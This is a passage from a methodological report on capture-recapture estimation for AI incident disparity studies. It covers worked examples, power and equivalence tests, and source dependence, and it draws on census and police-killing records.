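Researchers have made the comparison in step 4 with cancer records. *Comparison of Capture Rates of the National Cancer Database* checked how many of the 5,175,007 people with one of four common cancers in one US database, USCS, also appeared in another, the National Cancer Database. About 63 percent did. For diagnoses from 2017 to 2019, the share was 55 percent among Hispanic patients and 41 percent among American Indian and Alaska Native patients. With so many cases, chance can hardly explain gaps this large.

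### A worked example

In the example that opened this report, two equally exposed groups had 1,000 incidents each, and a database recorded 440 of group A's and 320 of group B's. Suppose that all the recorded incidents came from news reports or user complaints. The table splits them by source.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In both sources | 60 | 30 |
| News only | 140 | 170 |
| Complaints only | 240 | 120 |
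| All recorded incidents | 440 | 320 |
| All news | 200 | 200 |
| All complaints | 300 | 150 |
| Share of news incidents also in complaints | 30% | 15% |
| Share of complaint incidents also in news | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The analyst wants to know whether unequal coverage could have produced the observed ratio of 1.375.

To test the complaints, the analyst takes the 400 news incidents, 200 from each group. Complaints also record 90 of them. If complaints covered both groups equally, about 45 of the 90 should come from each group, but 60 come from A and 30 from B. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count, over both the matched and the unmatched incidents:

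> 15²/45 + 15²/45 + 15²/155 + 15²/155 = 12.9

Its square root is a z-score of about 3.6. If coverage were equal, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 7 to 23 percentage points.

To test the news, the analyst starts from the complaint incidents and counts how many the news also reports. It reports 60 of A's 300 and 30 of B's 150, or 20 percent of each. These results show that the fault is in the complaint source, which covers B half as well as A. Running two tests roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, so a cautious analyst would require a p-value below 0.025 in each, and the complaint result easily meets that threshold.

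The estimated totals are 200 × 300 ÷ 60 = 1,000 for A and 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000 for B. The corrected ratio is 1.0, so the apparent 37.5 percent excess in A disappears. The estimates match the true totals exactly because the example uses independent sources and has no random variation, but estimates from real data would scatter around the true totals.

#### How precise the corrected ratio is

An approximate interval for the corrected ratio is easiest to compute on a logarithmic scale. Each group contributes a variance of

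> (news only × complaints only) ÷ (overlap × all news × all complaints)

This is 0.0093 for A and 0.0227 for B. B contributes more because its overlap is only 30 incidents. The square root of the sum of the two values is 0.179, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.70 (1.0 ÷ 1.42) to 1.42 (1.0 × 1.42).

The interval includes the observed ratio of 1.375, so an analyst who looked only at the corrected ratio could not rule out that A really suffers more harm, despite clear evidence that complaints cover B less well. The corrected ratio is less precise because it depends on the estimated coverage of both sources, which adds the uncertainty in the news estimate. A test of whether total coverage differs (44 percent against 32 percent) gives a z-score of only about 1.9.

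Sordello and Small found the same pattern in simulations with three lists and an average of 500 cases in one group and 1,000 in the other. Their test could detect unequal coverage once the odds of a list recording a case were about 28 percent higher in one group. When they checked whether the corrected ratio differed from the observed one instead, the odds had to be about 49 percent higher. They recommend testing coverage directly.

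The corrected ratio is still necessary because gaps in two sources can cancel out, as Sordello and Small also point out. Suppose news covers 20 percent of A's incidents and 30 percent of B's, while complaints cover 30 percent of A's and 20 percent of B's. With 1,000 incidents in each group, both tests in step 4 would give a z-score of about 2.6. Yet the sources together would record 440 incidents for each group, so the observed ratio would be correct.

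#### Small overlaps

The formula for the total breaks down if no incident appears in both sources, because it then divides by zero. It also tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, in *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap*, discuss the usual remedy, the Chapman estimator:

> (all news + 1) × (all complaints + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1

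In the worked example, the correction gives 991 for A and 978 for B, a ratio of 1.01. The correction matters more when the two sources share only a few incidents.

Sangnawakij and colleagues also show that intervals from the standard variance formula can be too narrow in small samples. They recommend a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly simulating the data. The analyst uses the Chapman estimate to fill in the number of incidents missing from both sources, then draws a new set of incidents at random from the completed table. The analyst then discards the simulated incidents that neither source recorded and estimates the total again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the estimates form the interval. To get an interval for the corrected ratio, the analyst can simulate both groups and divide one total by the other each time.

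In simulations with independent sources and more than 50 true cases, these intervals contained the true total close to 95 percent of the time. Intervals from the formula contained it less often, especially when the two sources missed most cases.

Sangnawakij and colleagues applied the method to suicides that two Cambodian newspapers reported in 2012. Of these, 94 appeared only in the first newspaper, 52 only in the second, and 12 in both. The Chapman estimate is 534 suicides, more than three times the 158 in the newspapers. The variance formula gives a 95 percent interval of 300 to 769, and the bootstrap gives 360 to 941. In an AI incident study with a dozen overlapping incidents per group, each total could be similarly uncertain, and the ratio of two such totals would be even more uncertain.

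### Why a non-significant result does not show equal coverage

Sordello and Small suggest using the observed counts if the test finds no significant difference in coverage. This is reasonable if the test had a good chance of detecting any gap large enough to matter. With few incidents, it may have had very little chance of detecting such a gap, and if it missed one, the analyst would accept a distorted ratio.

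The chance that a test detects a gap of a given size is its power. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. Suppose that complaints really cover 30 percent of A's incidents and 20 percent of B's. With a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of news incidents needed in each group is

> n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

where 0.25 is the average of the two proportions, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. If the news covers 20 percent of incidents, each group must have suffered about 1,465 incidents for 293 to appear in the news.

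The requirement rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Complaint coverage of A | Complaint coverage of B | News incidents needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | about 121 |
| 30% | 20% | about 293 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,251 |

The worked example had 200 news incidents per group, which is plenty for detecting a difference between 30 and 15 percent. If the percentages had been 30 and 20, the test's power, or its chance of detecting the difference, would have been only about 64 percent. That power falls to 37 percent with 100 news incidents per group and to 21 percent with 50.

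With a gap of that size, if the news covers 20 percent of each group's incidents independently of complaints, total coverage is 44 percent for A and 36 percent for B. The observed ratio of A's incidents to B's would then be 1.22 times the true ratio, so an analyst could report a 22 percent disparity in harm even if the true rates were equal.

Collecting more data on the larger group helps only up to a point. Suppose B is a minority with 100 incidents in the news. Even if the analyst knew A's 30 percent exactly, the test would detect the difference from B's 20 percent only about 60 percent of the time. The number of incidents in the smaller group limits what the test can detect, and the smaller group is often the one whose under-reporting is in question.

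### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim that coverage is equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that coverage is equal, whereas an equivalence test starts from the assumption that it differs by an amount that matters, which the data then have to rule out. The analyst first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the actual difference is smaller.

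The margin should depend on how much error the analyst will accept in the final ratio. Suppose the analyst accepts an error of 10 percent, news covers 20 percent of both groups, and complaints cover 30 percent of A. Total coverage of A is then 44 percent. If complaints cover 25 percent of B, total coverage of B is 40 percent, and the observed ratio is off by a factor of 0.44 ÷ 0.40 = 1.10. A 10 percent tolerance therefore corresponds to a margin of 5 percentage points in complaint coverage.

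This calculation assumes that news coverage has no gap. If news coverage of B were also 5 points lower, at 15 percent, total coverage of B would fall to about 36 percent and the observed ratio would be off by 21 percent. An analyst who has to test both sources should therefore set a smaller margin for each, or set one margin for total coverage.

The test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks that A's coverage does not exceed B's by more than the margin, and the other checks the reverse. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

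Suppose that complaints also record 60 of 200 news incidents (30 percent) for A and 56 of 200 (28 percent) for B. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.66. The result is still inconclusive, because the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points, so coverage of B could be lower by much more than the 5-point margin. With ten times as many incidents and the same percentages, the interval would run from −0.4 to +4.4 points, and the analyst could conclude that any difference is within the margin.

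With 10,000 news incidents in each group, the same 2-point difference would be statistically significant, with a z-score of about 3.1. It would also pass the equivalence test, because the interval would run from about 0.9 to 3.1 points, so coverage would differ by too little to matter. If the news covers both groups equally, the difference would distort the observed ratio by only about 4 percent. An ordinary significance test can therefore flag a trivial difference in a large database and miss a serious one in a small database.

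The analyst has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen an interval that reaches 9.5 points can easily find reasons to accept a margin of 10. Publishing the margin and the reasoning behind it in advance guards against this.

In the original worked example, the news reported exactly 20 percent of the complaint incidents in both groups, but the 90 percent interval for the difference is plus or minus 6.6 points. That is too wide to pass the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, so the analyst has shown that complaints under-record B's incidents but not that the news covers the groups equally. This matters if the analyst wants to drop the complaints and compare the groups using the news alone. The news counts of 200 and 200 also give a ratio of 1.0, with a narrower interval of about 0.82 to 1.22, but that interval leaves out any error from unequal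 news coverage.

Showing equivalence takes far more data than detecting a large gap. If complaints cover 30 percent of both groups' incidents, an analyst needs about 1,440 news incidents per group for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 5-point margin. The entire AI Incident Database held roughly that many incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it. A 10-point margin lowers the requirement to about 360 per group, but it would allow the 22 percent distortion calculated above.

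## What two sources cannot rule out

A larger database makes the two-source test more precise, but the test still assumes that news media and complaints record incidents independently of each other. If this assumption fails for one group, the test can miss unequal coverage or indicate it where coverage is equal. More incidents from the same two sources won't reveal the error, because two sources provide too few counts to check the assumption.

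### Six counts and eight unknowns

Every incident falls into one of four cells: in both sources, in the news only, in the complaints only, or in neither. To describe a group fully, we need its true total and the probabilities of three cells (the fourth follows because they add up to one). That makes four unknowns, but the database supplies only three counts. With two groups, there are eight unknowns and six counts. Wolter (1986) observed the same about men and women in a census, in *Capture-Recapture Estimation in the Presence of a Known Sex Ratio*. Assuming the sources are independent removes one unknown from each group, which leaves just enough counts to solve for the rest.

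An analyst who drops that assumption needs a measure of the link between the sources. The usual one is the odds ratio:

> odds ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (news only × complaints only)

This divides the odds that an incident in the news is also in the complaints by the odds that an incident outside the news is in the complaints. An odds ratio of 1 means that the sources are independent. If it is above 1, incidents in one source are more likely than other incidents to be in the other source, and if it is below 1, they are less likely. Rearranging the definition gives the number of incidents in neither source. Adding the recorded incidents gives the group's total:

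> total = both + news only + complaints only + odds ratio × (news only × complaints only) ÷ both

For group A in the worked example, the total is 440 + 560 × the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 gives the earlier estimate of 1,000 incidents, 0.5 gives 720, and 2 gives 1,560. All three totals fit A's counts of 60, 140 and 240 exactly. The analyst cannot estimate the odds ratio from two sources because calculating it requires the unknown number of incidents missing from both.

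Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show that this problem arises with any number of lists. One cell is always missing, and a model can fit all the others perfectly whatever the missing cell contains. According to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), the recorded data are "completely uninformative" about total coverage without further assumptions. Sun and colleagues suggest assuming only a range for the odds ratio, which gives a range of totals. For group A, an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 would give a total between 720 and 1,560 incidents.

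Links between sources are common. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture*, give the example of patients who test positive for hepatitis A and then go to hospital, so that the laboratory and hospital lists share more people than chance would produce. Sun and colleagues note that severe cancer cases are more likely than mild ones to appear in both hospital discharge records and death certificates. Links can also be negative, as when two clinics each turn away patients from the other's area and so will share almost none.

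If the two sources are positively linked, they overlap more than independent sources would, so the standard estimate of the total is too low. A negative link makes the estimate too high.

### Two ways the test can fail

The table compares group A with two versions of group B. Each of the three suffers 1,000 incidents, so the true ratio is 1 in both comparisons.

| | Group A | Group B, 27% hidden | Group B, journalists use complaints |
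|---|---|---|---|
| In both sources | 60 | 44 | 100 |
| News only | 140 | 102 | 100 |
| Complaints only | 240 | 174 | 200 |
| All recorded incidents | 440 | 320 | 400 |
| Share of news incidents also in complaints | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of complaint incidents also in news | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Total estimated by assuming independence | 1,000 | 723 | 600 |
| Actual odds ratio | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Observed ratio, A to B | | 1.38 | 1.10 |
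| Corrected ratio, A to B | | 1.38 | 1.67 |

#### A bias that the test misses

Suppose 270 of B's incidents, its hidden share, cannot reach either source. They could be loan refusals by a credit model whose bias the applicants cannot see. Of the other 730 incidents, the news covers 20 percent and complaints cover 30 percent, the same rates as for A.

The test then detects no problem, because the recapture proportions for the two groups differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point (p = 0.98 for complaints and 0.96 for news). But the sources together cover only 32 percent of B's incidents, compared with 44 percent of A's. The corrected ratio is about 1.38, essentially the same as the observed one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 1.85. An analyst would report a statistically significant disparity and add that it remained after correcting for under-reporting.

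The test fails because it uses only incidents that reached at least one source. An incident that can't reach either source is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of every recapture proportion.

An equivalence test does not prevent this error either. With ten times as many incidents and the same percentages, the 90 percent interval for the difference in complaint coverage would run from about −2.7 to +2.5 points. That is well inside the 5-point margin, so the analyst would conclude that complaints cover the groups equally, even though they cover 30 percent of A's incidents and 22 percent of B's.

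If the sources are independent for all the incidents that can reach them, the size of the error follows from the two hidden shares:

> corrected ratio = true ratio × (1 − hidden share of A) ÷ (1 − hidden share of B)

If the same share of incidents is hidden in both groups, the corrected ratio of A to B is unaffected. But if 10 percent of A's incidents and 20 percent of B's are hidden, the corrected ratio is about 12 percent too high.

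The test is therefore best at finding differences that arise after an incident has become known as an AI harm, such as those caused by an English-only complaint form. It is worst at finding differences in whether victims notice a harm or attribute it to AI, because incidents they don't notice or attribute to AI are usually missing from both sources.

Different assumptions about how the chance of being recorded varies between individuals can fit the same data and give different totals. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) notes that this problem is obvious when some individuals have no chance of detection but persists when everyone has at least some minimum chance. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* lists bias from "uncountable persons" as a separate type of error.

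#### A false alarm

Now suppose that none of B's incidents are hidden, and that the news covers 20 percent of them and complaints cover 30 percent, as with A. The only difference is that journalists find many of B's incidents by reading complaints, perhaps because a community group collects the complaints and passes them on. The news then covers a third of the B incidents that drew complaints (100 of 300), but only a seventh of the others (100 of 700).

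Each source covers the two groups equally, but the test firmly rejects equal coverage for both sources. For complaints, it compares 60 of A's 200 news incidents with 100 of B's 200, which gives a z-score of about 4.1. For news, the z-score is about 3.7. An analyst would wrongly conclude that both sources cover B better than A.

The correction then makes the comparison less accurate. The recorded counts give a ratio of 1.10, which is slightly too high because B's sources overlap more and so record fewer different incidents. The analyst, assuming the sources are independent, estimates only 600 incidents for B and a ratio of 1.67, with a 95 percent interval from 1.34 to 2.08. Even the lower end of that interval is further from the true ratio than the uncorrected 1.10.

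A negative link can make B look worse off instead. Suppose companies settle many of B's complaints on condition that the victims stay silent, and the odds ratio is 0.5. With the same coverage by each source, B would have about 39 incidents in both, 161 in the news only and 261 in the complaints only. Both tests would again reject equal coverage, this time suggesting that the sources cover B less than A. The estimated total for B would be about 1,540, and the analyst would conclude that B suffers 54 percent more harm than A. Comparing the raw counts of 440 and 461 would have given a result within 5 percent of the truth.

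### Unequal chances within a group

Two sources can be dependent even if journalists never see a complaint and no news story prompts one. *Using Information from Demographic Analysis in Post-Enumeration Survey Estimation* (Bell, 1992) explains that sources can be independent for each individual and still be dependent for the group as a whole, because some individuals are easier to record than others. Census statisticians call the resulting error "correlation bias". *A probability model for census adjustment* (Freedman, Stark and Wachter, 2001) uses the term more narrowly, only for differences in behavior between the people a census counts and those it misses, and treats differences in capture rates between areas as a separate problem.

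Suppose that half of B's 1,000 incidents are serious and half are minor. The news covers 36 percent of the serious incidents and 4 percent of the minor ones. Complaints cover 50 percent of the serious incidents and 10 percent of the minor ones. Within each half, the sources are independent. Overall, the news covers 20 percent of B's incidents and complaints cover 30 percent. These rates are the same as for A, whose incidents are all equally easy to record.

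The serious half contributes 90 incidents to the overlap (500 × 0.36 × 0.50) and the minor half contributes 2 (500 × 0.04 × 0.10), so B's overlap is 92, compared with 60 for A. The estimated total for B is 200 × 300 ÷ 92, or about 652, and the corrected ratio is 1.53. The odds ratio for B as a whole is 2.4, even though neither source influenced the other.

If the database records severity, the analyst can estimate each half separately and recover the right total:

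> serious: 180 × 250 ÷ 90 = 500
>
> minor: 20 × 50 ÷ 2 = 500

This is the stratification that Sekar and Deming recommended, but the second estimate depends on an overlap of two incidents, so its approximate 95 percent interval is wide, from 140 to 1,800. The incidents that are hardest to record contribute most to the error and provide the least data for correcting it. Stratification also works only for characteristics that the database includes. A victim's confidence in dealing with officials and reporters could easily affect whether each source records an incident, but no incident database has a field for it.

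Chatterjee and Bhuyan, citing Hook and Regal (1982) and others, note that lists in public health and demography tend to be positively linked, so the standard method usually underestimates the total. Sun and colleagues describe a check, also devised by Hook and Regal, in which the analyst leaves out one list at a time to see whether the estimate changes. This check requires at least three lists.

Unequal chances can also push the estimate up. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* describes two equally populous regions, where one list mostly captures people from the first and the other mostly captures people from the second. The lists then share few people, and an analyst who pools the regions will overestimate the population. The same could happen if the national press covers harms in cities while a consumer agency hears mainly from rural areas. An analyst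 who doesn't know which pattern applies can't predict the direction of the error.

### Is dependence equal across groups?

A common way to keep the comparison valid is to assume that the link between the sources is equally strong in both groups. If this is true, the test works. Two groups with the same coverage by each source and the same odds ratio must have the same recapture proportions, so only chance can produce a false alarm. Conversely, if the odds ratio and both recapture proportions match, total coverage must match too.

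The assumption also limits how far the corrected ratio can be wrong. In the original worked example, where complaints cover B half as well as A, the ratio is

> (440 + 560 × odds ratio) ÷ (320 + 680 × odds ratio)

This ratio falls from 1.375 towards 0.82 (560 ÷ 680) as the common odds ratio rises from 0 without limit. It is 1.0 if the sources are independent and 0.90 if the odds ratio is 3. So if the sources are not negatively associated, the true ratio lies between 0.82 and 1.0, apart from sampling error. The false-alarm example doesn't meet the assumption of a common odds ratio, since the odds ratio is 1 for A and 3 for B.

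#### Wolter's test on the 1980 US census

Wolter examined the assumption with real data. The US Census Bureau had matched the 1980 census to a household survey, the Current Population Survey, which provided two lists of people and two groups, men and women. Wolter also had the true ratio of men to women at each age, which demographers had worked out separately from records of births, deaths and immigration. This ratio removes one of the eight unknowns, and a further assumption about dependence removes another. The six counts are then enough to estimate the remaining six unknowns.

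Wolter first assumed that the odds ratio was the same for men and women. For Black people aged 20 to 24, this gave an odds ratio of 142 and implied that the census had covered only 14.3 percent of the men. The total number of Black men that age would then have been 7.9 million, although the census had counted 1.2 million. Wolter found this unbelievable because there was strong evidence that the census had reached a much larger share of them. In some other groups, the estimated odds ratio was negative, which is impossible. Wolter concluded that the assumption was probably wrong.

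The estimate went so far off because the method added nearly equal numbers of men and women to lists that were missing many more men. The two lists together contained 1,273,914 Black men aged 20 to 24 and 1,462,345 Black women, or 0.87 men per woman, while the true ratio was 0.976. If the lists were independent, about 46,900 people of each sex would be missing from both. Multiplying both numbers by the same odds ratio keeps them nearly equal, so it takes an odds ratio of 142 to raise the ratio of men to women from 0.87 to 0.976.

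Small errors in the data can change an estimate like this greatly, so the figure of 142 should not be taken literally. But even if the true ratio had been 0.92 men per woman, equal dependence would have required an odds ratio of about 19 and a census that covered only 52 percent of the men.

Wolter then assumed independence for women only and set the men's odds ratio at the value the known sex ratio required. The results were much more plausible. The table shows them for Black adults aged 20 to 34, beside the coverage calculated from the overlap alone.

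| Age | Census coverage of women, from overlap | Census coverage of men, from overlap | Census coverage of men, using the known sex ratio | Odds ratio for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 86.7% | 85.8% | 77.0% | 4.2 |
| 25–29 | 87.6% | 86.4% | 72.6% | 7.7 |
| 30–34 | 88.0% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 8.3 |

This is a real example of a bias that the two-source test misses. The recapture proportions for men and women differ by only about one percentage point, so an analyst with a 5-point margin would probably have declared coverage equal, but the known sex ratio implies a gap of 10 to 15 points. Black men whom the census missed were also much more likely than others to be missing from the survey, and the overlap does not include anyone missing from both.

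These figures assume that the two sources were independent for women, which Wolter could not verify. Relaxing that assumption still leaves men with a higher odds ratio than women. If the women's odds ratio at ages 20 to 24 had been 2, the men's would have had to be about 5.2 to match the known sex ratio. The model did less well for children and very old people, for whom some odds ratios still came out negative and Wolter had to set them to zero.

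Bell found a similar pattern in the 1990 census. Bell assumed independence for women and tried four ways of modeling the dependence for men. All four gave higher undercounts than the standard method for Black men aged 20 and over and for other men aged 30 and over. The four estimates generally differed less from each other than from the standard estimate, so the direction of the bias was fairly secure even though its size depended on the method.

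#### Why a disparity study cannot copy this method

Wolter's method requires the true ratio between the groups, which birth records supply for men and women in a population. For AI harms, the equivalent would be the true ratio of A's incidents to B's, which is what a disparity study is meant to measure.

Chatterjee and Bhuyan note that disease surveillance also often lacks a reliable ratio, and they propose a substitute. They assume that the sources are independent in one group and that the list compiled first covers both groups equally well. They consider equal coverage a reasonable assumption when there is "possibly" no prejudice. The method gives the correct total for B in the false-alarm example, with complaints as the first list. Complaints cover 30 percent of A's incidents (60 of 200), so B's 300 complaint incidents imply a total of 1,000. In the original worked example, where complaints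 cover B less well than A, the same formula gives 150 ÷ 0.30 = 500 incidents for B and a ratio of 2.0, which is further from the true ratio than the raw 1.375. The method assumes equal coverage in one source, which is part of what the analyst set out to test.

An older estimator by Nour, which Chatterjee and Bhuyan also describe, allows for a positive link without a second group. It requires each list to cover more than half of the population, but AI incident sources probably cover far less.

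Borrowing an odds ratio from a larger population is also risky. Bell warns that an odds ratio from national data is unsuitable for smaller areas because people differ in their chances of being counted. Pooling the areas creates extra dependence, so the national figure tends to overcorrect within each area, an error Bell calls "reverse correlation bias". An odds ratio estimated from all AI incidents could similarly be wrong for chatbot incidents or hiring incidents alone.

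### How the 2020 census handled the problem

The Census Bureau still measures census coverage with two lists. After the 2020 census, it ran a Post-Enumeration Survey with a sample of 161,000 addresses and matched the people it found to the census. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the Bureau keeps the two operations separate so that the lists stay independent. Survey staff compile their own address list instead of using the census list. Because some people are more likely to be counted than others, statisticians group people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether they own or rent their home. More recently, they have used logistic regression to account for such factors.

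An AI incident researcher can copy the statistical adjustments but cannot keep the sources separate, because journalists and complainants can read each other's work. Even the Census Bureau does not rely on separation alone. A person who avoids government forms may avoid both the census and its follow-up survey, however carefully the staff keep them apart. Wachter and Freedman (2000) estimated in *The Fifth Cell* that 3 million people were missing from both the 1990 census and the adjusted counts based on that survey.

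Census Bureau slides describe plans to "continue the historic practice of a correlation bias adjustment" for 2020. In the revised estimates for 2000, this adjustment relied on sex ratios from demographic records, much as Wolter's method had. The Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003) cites uncertainty about the adjustment as one reason to keep basing later population estimates on the official 2000 counts.

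The survey and the demographic records agree closely for some groups in 2020. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* reports that the net undercount for men aged 30 to 49 was 3.05 percent in the survey and 3.2 percent in the demographic analysis. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because an adjustment based on demographic sex ratios pulls the survey's figures for men towards the demographic ones.

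A sex ratio also reveals dependence between the census and the survey only when that dependence differs between men and women. If the men and women of a minority group were equally likely to avoid both sources, the ratio would look normal and the estimates would miss people of both sexes. Detecting this requires a reliable outside total for the whole group, which some groups lack. The National Academies explain that demographic analysis separates Black from non-Black residents but does not cover other racial groups, because birth and death records have gaps.

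For Hispanic residents, demographers have only experimental estimates, which cover people under 30. Those for children under five range from a slight overcount to a 14 percent undercount, depending mainly on how demographers decide which babies are Hispanic. Yet the survey's estimate of the net undercount of Hispanic residents rose from 1.54 percent in 2010 to 4.99 percent in 2020, one of the largest changes for any group. The National Academies list failure of independence among the possible errors in the survey, but the Bureau's published margins of error cover only sampling error.

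## Studies that tested for unequal reporting by race

Researchers have used overlapping lists to test whether American records miss more deaths in one racial group than in another. Deaths suit this method better than most AI harms, because a death leaves an official record and a name that researchers can match. But each of the two studies below left one kind of unequal reporting untested. A dispute over killings in Peru shows how much the choice of method can matter when sources cover one group far better than another.

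### Police killings in the United States

When someone dies violently in the United States, a coroner or medical examiner describes the cause on the death certificate, and a computer program or trained coder assigns a code based on that description. If the description of a fatal police shooting doesn't mention the police, the death usually gets the code for assault and is missing from the official count of deaths from "legal intervention". *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this happens by matching death certificates to The Counted, a list that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports.

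The Counted listed 1,146 deaths for 2015. Feldman and colleagues removed 60 that did not fit the official definition, such as those of pedestrians accidentally hit by police cars. They looked up the remaining 1,086 people in a national index of death certificates and found 991. Of these, 444 had a legal intervention code and 547 did not. Assuming that the other 95 would split in the same proportions, they estimated that 487 deaths were in both The Counted and the official data, and 599 were only in The Counted. A further 36 deaths had the legal intervention code but were missing from The Counted.

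The two-source formula gives an estimate of about 44 deaths in neither list (599 × 36 ÷ 487) and a total of 1,166 deaths (95 percent interval 1,153 to 1,184). The news list therefore covered about 93 percent of the deaths and the certificates about 45 percent.

#### How much dependence could change the total

The two lists may not be independent, because both rely on the police. Departments issue the press releases that journalists use and supply the reports that coroners read, so a department that hides its role in a death could keep it out of both lists. To allow for this, Feldman and colleagues used the highest value of dependence that Lum and Ball had collected from studies of homicides in five other countries, which was 0.93, from Syria. This value corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5 and raises the estimated number of deaths in neither list from 44 to about 112. The total rises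 only to 1,233, and the news list's coverage falls to 88 percent.

The total is stable because the news list is nearly complete. But if the link were much stronger, with an odds ratio of 8, the total would be about 1,476 and the news list would cover 74 percent of it. That ratio is close to the highest that Wolter estimated for Black men in the 1980 census.

Dependence between lists also matters more when both lists miss many deaths. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had earlier compared two law enforcement lists that each held about half of the deaths, and estimated 928 deaths a year. Lum and Ball allowed for dependence in the same data and estimated 1,250, which is 35 percent higher. Allowing for dependence raised the estimate from The Counted and the certificates by 6 percent. *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) replaced the 1,500 first printed with Lum and Ball's figure.

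#### Which deaths the certificates missed

Certificates missed 86 percent of deaths that did not involve a firearm, compared with 53 percent of those that did. Only six of 46 deaths after Taser use had the legal intervention code. Certificates missed 38 percent of deaths in the richest fifth of counties and between 58 and 63 percent in each of the other four fifths. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, the share missed ranged from 18 percent in Washington to 100 percent in Oklahoma.

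Certificates also missed 61 percent of Black victims, 59 percent of Hispanic victims and 52 percent of white victims, and these differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04). The certificates recorded 103 of the 265 Black victims on the news list (39 percent) and 250 of the 516 white victims (48 percent), a gap with a z-score of about 2.5.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when Feldman and colleagues adjusted for differences between states and counties. The odds that a certificate missed a Black victim were then 1.50 times those for a white victim (95 percent interval 0.85 to 2.66). Also adjusting for the other characteristics, such as firearm use and county income, reduced the figure to 1.27 (0.67 to 2.42). They concluded that the odds of under-reporting did not vary by race.

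That conclusion applies to deaths in similar places and circumstances, but correcting a national ratio between racial groups requires the raw gap. If Black victims die more often in states where coroners omit police involvement, the national count will miss a larger share of them even if every coroner treats all races alike. The adjusted gap helps to show what causes the raw gap.

The raw gap is large enough to hide part of the racial disparity in police killings. In 2015, Black people made up 13.0 percent of the US population and white people 62.6 percent. Among the matched deaths, the news list implies that police killed Black people at about 2.5 times the white rate, but the deaths with the official code imply a ratio of only 2.0. Feldman and colleagues advise caution in comparing groups with national certificate data alone.

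The adjusted result does not show equal reporting either. Its interval includes reporting odds a third lower for Black victims and more than twice as high, so it would fail any reasonable equivalence test.

#### The direction that remained untested

Feldman and colleagues tested whether certificates cover each race equally, treating the news list as a random sample of all deaths. They did not test whether the news list covers each race equally, because they could not examine the characteristics of the deaths missing from it. They suspected that the list missed deaths in rural areas, which have fewer local reporters and some newspapers that are not online.

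Because the list is nearly complete, uneven news coverage could distort its ratio of Black to white deaths only to a limited extent. If the sources are independent, The Counted missed about 80 deaths. The ratio would be 27 percent higher than in the list if all 80 victims were Black (374 to 553 instead of 294 to 553), and 13 percent lower if all 80 were white. The error is probably much smaller than either extreme, but the study provides no evidence on its direction.

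#### The estimates in The Lancet

*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in *The Lancet*, covers a much longer period and estimates that death certificates missed 17,100 of the 30,800 deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018, or 55.5 percent. It compares death rates rather than matching individual deaths, using the certificates, The Counted and two similar databases, Fatal Encounters and Mapping Police Violence, for each state, year and racial group. A regression model then estimates how far the certificates fell short in each state and group.

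The table sets their results beside the raw percentages from the matched deaths.

| Victims | Share missing from certificates, matched deaths, 2015 | Share missing from certificates, modelled rates, 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.1% | 59.5% |
| White | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Hispanic | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| Other groups | 43.8% | 32.6% |

Both studies find the most under-reporting for Black victims. Death certificates understate the ratio of Black to white deaths by about 20 percent using the 2015 figures, but by only about 8 percent using the modelled figures. The studies also differ on whether certificates miss Hispanic victims more or less often than white victims.

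The 2015 difference between Hispanic and white victims could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). The modelled figure has a different weakness. For the first three to 17 years from 1980, depending on the state, more than 90 percent of certificates did not record ethnicity, so the model fills the gap by projecting later patterns backwards. Comparing totals also makes the results sensitive to how each source classifies people. If a newspaper describes a man as Hispanic and his certificate describes him as white, his death adds to the apparent under-reporting of Hispanic deaths and reduces that of white deaths. Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each person's race from The Counted.

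The Lancet estimates cannot fill the gap in the 2015 study, because they rely on the assumption that The Counted included every death. Any racial bias in its coverage would carry over into the corrections. The two studies' agreement about Black victims is also weaker confirmation than it seems, since both compared death certificates with the same news-based list.

### Child-maltreatment deaths and a three-list test

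Sordello and Small developed their test to check whether records of fatal child maltreatment cover Black and white children equally. They used the National Violent Death Reporting System, which collects death certificates, police reports and coroners' reports from participating states. The system had records of 1,983 deaths of children aged 10 or under from 2010 to 2015. They built three lists of maltreatment deaths from these records, one for each type of document.

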